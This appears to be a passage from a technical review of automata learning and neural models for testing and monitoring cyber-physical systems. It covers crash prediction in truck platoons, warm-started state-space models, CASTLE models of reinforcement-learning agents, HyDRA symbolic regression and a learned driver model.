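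If one run in 1,000 ended in a crash, 100,000 runs would include 100 crashes, and the network would detect about 95 of them. It would also predict crashes in about 1,860 of the 99,900 safe runs, so only about 5% of its crash predictions would be correct.

| Share of runs that crash | Share of alarms that are true | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7% (evaluation set) | 93% | 0.94 |
| 1.1% (learning tests) | 36% | 0.52 |
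| 0.1% (assumed) | 5% | 0.09 |

The network is the same in every row. If one run in 1,000 ended in a crash, the network would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%, roughly a twentieth of the derived rate, for half its alarms to be true. Classification error is no better a guide at that frequency, because it would be about 1.9% for the network and 0.1% for a program that never predicts a crash.

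Brabec and colleagues also show that the F1 ranking of two classifiers can reverse when the frequency changes. If the error counts derived above are roughly right, this cannot happen with the two networks, because the output-directed network both detects more crashes and raises fewer false alarms. Its precision would be higher than that of the random-testing network at any frequency.

The 5% figure assumes that both rates carry over to ordinary driving, and they may not. Output-directed tests that don't cause a crash probably include many near misses, which are harder to label than a truck cruising at a safe distance, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving could be much lower than 1.9%. The detection rate could also be lower, because crashes on the road may happen in ways that the automaton never represented. The calculation is therefore only a reason to measure both rates on realistic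 runs.

Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable also depends on the consequences of an alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated the acceptable rate for robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. In one of their main experiments, 66 of 481 runs failed, or about one in seven. Across the main experiments, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the unnecessary restarts outweighed its benefit. The tolerable rate falls roughly in proportion to the odds of failure, so a rate of 1.9% would be acceptable for those robots but far too high for a system that fails once in 1,000 runs.

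Even 5% precision is useful to a tester who reruns each predicted crash on the simulator. About one in 20 reruns would produce a real crash, compared with one in 1,000 runs without the network.

### Putting the automaton into the network's starting weights

The Graz team used its automaton only to choose training data, and the network started from random weights. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) instead use an automaton to set the starting weights.

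Their networks are state-space models, which update a state vector $x$ from an input vector $\mu$ by a linear rule and compute the output $y$ from it:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,\mu(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

Bonassi, Mattsson and Schön (2025) explain in *From system identification to sequence models* that computers can process linear updates of this kind in parallel along a sequence, which a traditional recurrent network does not allow. They also call the choice of starting weights crucial for accuracy. A poor choice makes the model's memory change too slowly or too fast.

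Fishell and colleagues proved that such a model can reproduce any Moore machine exactly. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state. For example, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can represent the two states of a brake controller, "cruising" and "braking". The matrix $A$ leaves the state unchanged. The input vector encodes the current state and current input as a pair, and each pair has its own column in $B$, equal to the new state minus the old one. If the input is "close" while the controller is cruising, the column is $(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$. Adding it to $(1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$, the braking state. The matrix $C$ then translates the state into an output. Before training, the method adds small random numbers to the zero entries so that the model can move away from the automaton.

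They tested this on arbiters from the benchmarks of the SYNTCOMP competition. Arbiters are controllers that decide which of several clients may use a shared resource. They added a rule that no client may receive more than three grants above the average. To obey it, a controller has to keep count over its entire history, which no finite-state machine can do. The automaton for the original arbiter therefore only approximated the new behaviour, and the models that started from it had an initial accuracy between 10% and 50%.

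Models that started from the automaton converged two to five times faster than randomly initialised ones. On average, they reached 90% accuracy 243 epochs earlier. In one case with five clients, the model that started from the automaton was almost perfect after 300 epochs, while the randomly initialised one had reached only 60% after 950.

A second experiment compared automata learning with randomly initialised neural state-space models on systems with finitely many states. Active automata learning reproduced 77.3% of the benchmarks perfectly, and the neural models 33.3%. The claim that the neural models needed "orders of magnitude more data" depends on how the data are counted, as the Graz saving does. Fishell and colleagues counted each training sequence once per epoch. For a kitchen timer that both methods learned perfectly, this gives 4.5 million samples for the neural model, compared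 with 1,878 queries for active learning. But the neural model trained on 9,000 different sequences, about five times the number of queries.

Applying the idea to the trucks would require extending the construction to continuous quantities, because the arbiters have symbolic inputs and outputs, whereas the Graz network receives an acceleration and predicts speeds and distances. Size is another obstacle. For 6,011 states and six commands, the matrix $B$ alone would have about 217 million entries, compared with about 41,500 adjustable weights for a single layer of 100 LSTM cells with the Graz inputs and outputs. Fishell and colleagues already ran out of graphics memory on some arbiters with five and six clients. Using the automaton to choose the training data avoids the size problem, because the network's size does not depend on the number of states.

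## Using the method to validate systems that contain learned parts

The following truck in the 2019 study ran a conventional controller designed by engineers. Only the models of its behaviour, the automaton and the network, were learned. The study therefore provides no evidence about learned controllers, such as a neural network trained to keep a safe distance.

We infer that the method could be extended to learned controllers, because it treats the system as a black box and the steps would be the same whatever the controller contains. The results might be worse, however, because a learned controller can react very differently to two almost equal distances. A mapper with fixed ranges would then often give the same symbol to situations with different outcomes.

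Aichernig and colleagues suggested using their behaviour model to replace a slow simulation, monitor a running system and intervene before an accident. They tested none of these uses, but conjectured that the model would be effective for monitoring and intervention.

### Replacing a slow simulator

If a network predicts runs faster than the simulator computes them, engineers can use it to screen many more command sequences. Whether this saves time overall depends on the difference in speed, which the 2019 experiments did not measure. Building the network took about 265,000 simulator runs, including those used to learn the automaton and 5,000 output-directed tests. If the network were 100 times as fast as the simulator, it would start to save time after about 268,000 screened sequences, not counting training time. The network is therefore worth building for a simulator that engineers will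 use heavily for years, but not for a single test campaign.

An engineer can identify false alarms by replaying each predicted crash on the original simulator or, if that is safe, on the real system. This does not reveal crashes that the network missed, because the engineer replays only the predicted ones.

One remedy is to replay a random sample of the "safe" sequences as well. If a sample of 3,000 produced no crashes, the engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the sequences labelled safe end in a crash. The result would apply only to sequences generated in the same way.

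A change to the controller also makes the network outdated, because its training data describe the old behaviour. The engineer could run the same 5,000 command sequences on the new version and retrain the network without learning a new automaton. But sequences that led to a crash with the old controller may be harmless with the new one, and the new one may crash in situations that the old automaton never contained. After a large change, the engineer would need to learn the automaton again too.

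### Warning of a crash in time

In the evaluation, the 2019 network received the leader's whole command sequence, including the braking that caused the crash. It could therefore predict when a known series of commands would lead to a collision, but a monitor on the road does not have access to the leader's future commands.

After training on 2,000 output-directed sequences, the network predicted the exact time step for 41.8% of the crashes it detected. With random testing, that share stayed below 30% even after training on 200,000 sequences. These figures leave out missed crashes. The team also measured timing error as an absolute difference, so a prediction one step late counted the same as one a step early, even though a late prediction is useless to a monitor.

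Even a correct warning must come early enough for the follower to brake. The simulation modelled small remote-controlled trucks, and the leader could brake at up to 1.5 metres per second squared. If the follower can brake equally hard, it needs one second and 0.75 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If the warning came one time step (0.25 seconds) before the collision, braking would remove only a quarter of that speed.

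To warn earlier, the monitor could simulate possible futures. The mapper's commands use five different accelerations, so if each command lasts half a second, there are 625 possible patterns over two seconds. A computer could probably check them all, but if the monitor warned whenever any pattern led to a crash, it might warn almost constantly in a closely spaced platoon. It would also need an estimate of how likely each pattern is.

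The network would have to change as well. Its inputs do not include the measured distance, so a radar reading could not correct a prediction that had drifted from reality. All training runs also started from the same initial state and lasted 64 seconds, while a truck on a motorway drives for hours. A version that takes recent measurements as inputs could start predicting at any point in a drive, but the team would have to train and evaluate it separately.

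Aichernig and colleagues criticised monitors that other researchers had derived from hand-written platoon models, because nobody knew how well the monitors would perform in practice. The same objection applies to a monitor based on the 2019 network until someone tests it on a running platoon.

### Intervening before the crash

A system that intervenes has to predict what will happen both if it brakes and if it doesn't. The 2019 network cannot compare these outcomes because it has no input for the follower's actions. It learned how the follower behaves under its usual controller, and the training data do not contain the behaviour that results when an emergency system overrides this controller.

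The training runs would therefore have to include interventions at different times and strengths. They would also have to include the vehicles behind, because unnecessary hard braking can cause the collision the system is meant to prevent. The 2019 simulation had only one follower, so it could not show such collisions.

### Learning a model of an agent's surroundings

Aichernig's group later studied controllers produced by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In 2023, Tappler and colleagues, including Aichernig, published CASTLE, a method that learns a model of such an agent's environment. They tested it on four standard control tasks, including Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags.

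The model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. Because it is probabilistic, it avoids much of the growth in the number of states that occurred with the 2019 automaton.

CASTLE starts from 2,500 recorded attempts by a trained agent and proceeds as follows:

1. It reduces each set of measurements to a few features. Lunar Lander has eight measurements, and the features should keep the information that determines which action the agent chooses.
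2. It groups similar situations into clusters, whose numbers serve as output symbols. It also marks the start of each attempt and whether it ended in success or failure.
3. It arranges the recordings in a tree and merges branches whose continuations do not differ significantly. The result is the Markov decision process.
4. It computes a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state. The policy chooses the action with the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal.
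5. It runs this policy in the real environment, adds the new recordings to the old ones and learns the model again. In most experiments this happened 25 times, with 50 new attempts each time.

For step 4, let $V(s)$ be the best achievable probability of success from state $s$. It is 1 for a goal state and 0 for a failure, and for all other states

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

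Suppose that firing the engine leads with probability 0.9 to a state from which 80% of landings succeed, and otherwise to a crash. Its value is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If switching the engine off leads directly to a safe landing with probability 0.6, the policy fires the engine. (The numbers are invented.)

The model may be wrong about which state the spacecraft is in, so during step 5 CASTLE keeps up to four candidate states. It gives more weight to those whose clusters lie close to the current measurements.

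The final models had between 213 and 1,122 states, although the recordings contained between 210,000 and 560,000 different situations. For two of the tasks, the team compared features made partly by hand with features from linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for the combinations of measurements best able to separate the agent's actions. The other task in the table, Acrobot, is to swing a two-part pendulum up to a given height.

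| Task | Features | States | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | partly by hand | 1,122 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | automatic | 1,100 | 35% |
| Acrobot, within 130 steps | partly by hand | 472 | 82% |
| Acrobot, within 130 steps | automatic | 482 | 35% |

The models for each task are almost the same size, so the difference comes from what the features preserve. A person still had to find good features, just as someone had to design the mapper in 2019. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, says this took a few hours of trying out arithmetic combinations of the measurements. The effort could be much greater for a system with hundreds of sensor values.

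When the Lunar Lander policies failed to land, they usually left the spacecraft hovering near the site, and the team reported no crashes. The success rates show that the models are accurate enough for planning. They are weaker evidence of accuracy in dangerous situations, because the first recordings came from a competent agent and later ones from policies designed to reach the goal. To study crashes, a tester could make failure the target, much as output-directed testing did for the trucks. Tappler and colleagues left the use of such models as runtime monitors to future work.

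### Testing two agents against each other

In his doctoral thesis, which Aichernig supervised, Muškardin used CASTLE to test trained agents. A tester often cannot tell whether a failure is the agent's fault, since failure may be unavoidable in some situations. He therefore put two agents into similar situations and compared how often each failed.

The situations came from CASTLE's clusters. Muškardin first measured how much the choice of action matters in a state $s$:

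$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward that an agent expects after action $a$. If the best action is worth 90 and the worst 10, the importance is 80. Adding up these values for all visits to a cluster favours situations that are both critical and common.

For each of the ten most important clusters, CASTLE learned a policy that steers the system there. One of the agents then took over and either completed the task or failed. The agents took turns for up to 8,000 runs per cluster, stopping early if a statistical test showed a significant difference between their failure rates.

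For Lunar Lander, Muškardin compared agents trained with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO. Their average rewards were almost equal, at 280 and 283, but their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and the PPO agent failed more often in all eight. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both agents had a perfect average score of 200, but the DQN agent failed significantly more often in six clusters. An average over ordinary attempts can therefore miss weaknesses that appear when testing starts from selected situations.

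The statistical procedure overstates the certainty of each result. It repeats a test with a 5% error rate after every run and stops at the first significant difference, so the chance of finding a difference where none exists is well above 5%. The overall pattern in Lunar Lander is more convincing than the result for any one cluster, because all eight differences favoured the same agent. If the differences had been accidental, with either agent equally likely to do worse, this would have happened only once in 128 cases.

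A failure in Lunar Lander could be a timeout rather than a crash, so more failures do not necessarily mean more crashes. The method also requires a finite set of actions, so testing a learned truck controller that can choose any acceleration would need a different way of selecting features, or a version of the controller restricted to a few accelerations.

Muškardin also took part in earlier work that used learned models to intervene during an agent's training. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues learned a Markov decision process from an agent's earlier attempts in small grid worlds and used it to block actions that were much less likely to stay safe than the best one available. This prevented many safety violations as the model improved, but the agent began without protection because the first model contained no information about danger.

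### Formulas instead of network weights

The 2019 network returns speeds and distances, but an engineer cannot tell from its weights why it predicts a crash. Plambeck, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of hybrid systems with dynamics-based modeling through symbolic regression*, offer a readable alternative called HyDRA. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The search starts with random formulas built from operations such as addition and square roots, then repeatedly alters and combines the best ones.

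HyDRA fits a formula to a short piece of a recording and extends the piece step by step. When the formula no longer fits, even after adjustment, HyDRA assumes that the system has switched modes, such as from accelerating to braking, and starts a new piece. It then assigns pieces to the same mode if it can fit one formula to all of them. Finally, it trains a decision tree to recognise the current mode from the measurements. To predict a value, HyDRA uses the tree to select a mode and then applies that mode's formula.

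The benchmarks were two electrical circuits, a bouncing ball, a power converter and two connected water tanks. Plambeck and colleagues compared HyDRA with two earlier methods, FaMoS and HAutLearn, which assume linear differential equations and could not handle the circuits. The table gives the mean squared prediction errors in millionths.

| System | HyDRA | FaMoS | HAutLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 52 | 1,090,000 | 627,000 |
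| Power converter | 0.67 | 3.97 | 3.92 |
| Tanks, with a helpful term supplied | 2.31 | 0.10 | 4.83 |
| Tanks, without it | 8.58 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Plambeck and colleagues describe the results for the converter and the tanks as similar. All the errors were small, but HyDRA's error for the tanks was 60 to 80 times as large as the others' when it lacked the helpful term. That term, the square root of the difference between the water levels, determines the flow from one tank to the other. HyDRA found the correct equations when it had the term, but otherwise its formula approximated the flow using only the level of the first tank.

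The ball shows why it helps to be able to read a model. HyDRA correctly treated the whole recording as one mode, while the other methods found four. Its published formula for the height at step $k$ is

$$x(k) = 2x(k-1) - x(k-2) + \frac{0.006}{x(k-1)}.$$

The first two terms continue the ball's motion at constant speed. Gravity should then lower the result by about 0.001 metres at each step of 0.01 seconds, but the formula has no such term, and its last term raises the ball instead. The typical error for a single step is only about 7 millimetres because the formula receives the two latest measured heights. If it used its own predictions instead, the missing gravity alone would cause an error of almost five metres after one second. An engineer can spot this flaw by reading the formula, but would need longer tests to find it in a network. A crash predictor has to predict many steps ahead, so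 one-step accuracy would be a poor reason to trust it.

In *Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input–output time-series data*, Gurung, Waga and Suenaga (2023) represent a bounce differently, by combining polynomial differential equations with explicit jumps. The ball can therefore fall under gravity and reverse its velocity when it hits the floor. But they assume that no two modes have the same equations and that at most one kind of transition leads from any mode to another.

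Several limits would affect the use of HyDRA on the trucks. It learns formulas for one output at a time, so the mode changes found for each of the platoon model's three outputs would have to be reconciled. Its simulated data contained almost no noise. The tank model mispredicted the beginning of a test run whose starting levels differed from those in training. HyDRA needs recordings that cover every mode, which the Graz tests could help supply. Computing time would also matter, since learning the tank model with the helpful term took about three hours on a personal computer.

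A readable model suits a system with a few modes that follow short equations. A neural controller may have no such structure, and symbolic regression could produce many fragments or long formulas that nobody can interpret. A neural network would be a more practical model for screening such a system. An engineer could still fit formulas to the runs just before a predicted crash, where an explanation is most useful.

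### Modelling the driver

In a partly automated car, the human driver may be the component without a specification. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learned an automaton of a simulated driver following another car. The driver was a program in ACT-R, a framework from psychology that imitates perception, memory and decisions in 50-millisecond cycles. They learned the automaton with AALpy, a library that Muškardin, Aichernig and others had developed.

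The inputs were four levels of time headway, the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. The outputs were the driver's chosen acceleration and the mental steps that led to it. The resulting Mealy machine had only 13 states and 52 transitions.

The researchers then combined it with models of both cars and sensor errors, and treated driving as a game between the automation and everything it cannot control. The program UPPAAL searched for a strategy that keeps the follower behind the leader whatever the other side does. The resulting controller accepts the driver's choice when the situation is safe, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when the risk is high. In one simulated situation, the driver wanted to accelerate although the headway had fallen to zero, and the controller braked instead.

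Unlike the 2019 network, this model includes the effect of an intervention, so it can help decide when to brake. But its guarantee holds only for the learned driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues planned to test each strategy against the full ACT-R program and improve the automaton whenever the strategy failed, but they had not yet done so. They added the timing by hand and did not compare the automaton with real drivers. The automaton is also deterministic, whereas people do not always react the same way to the same gap.
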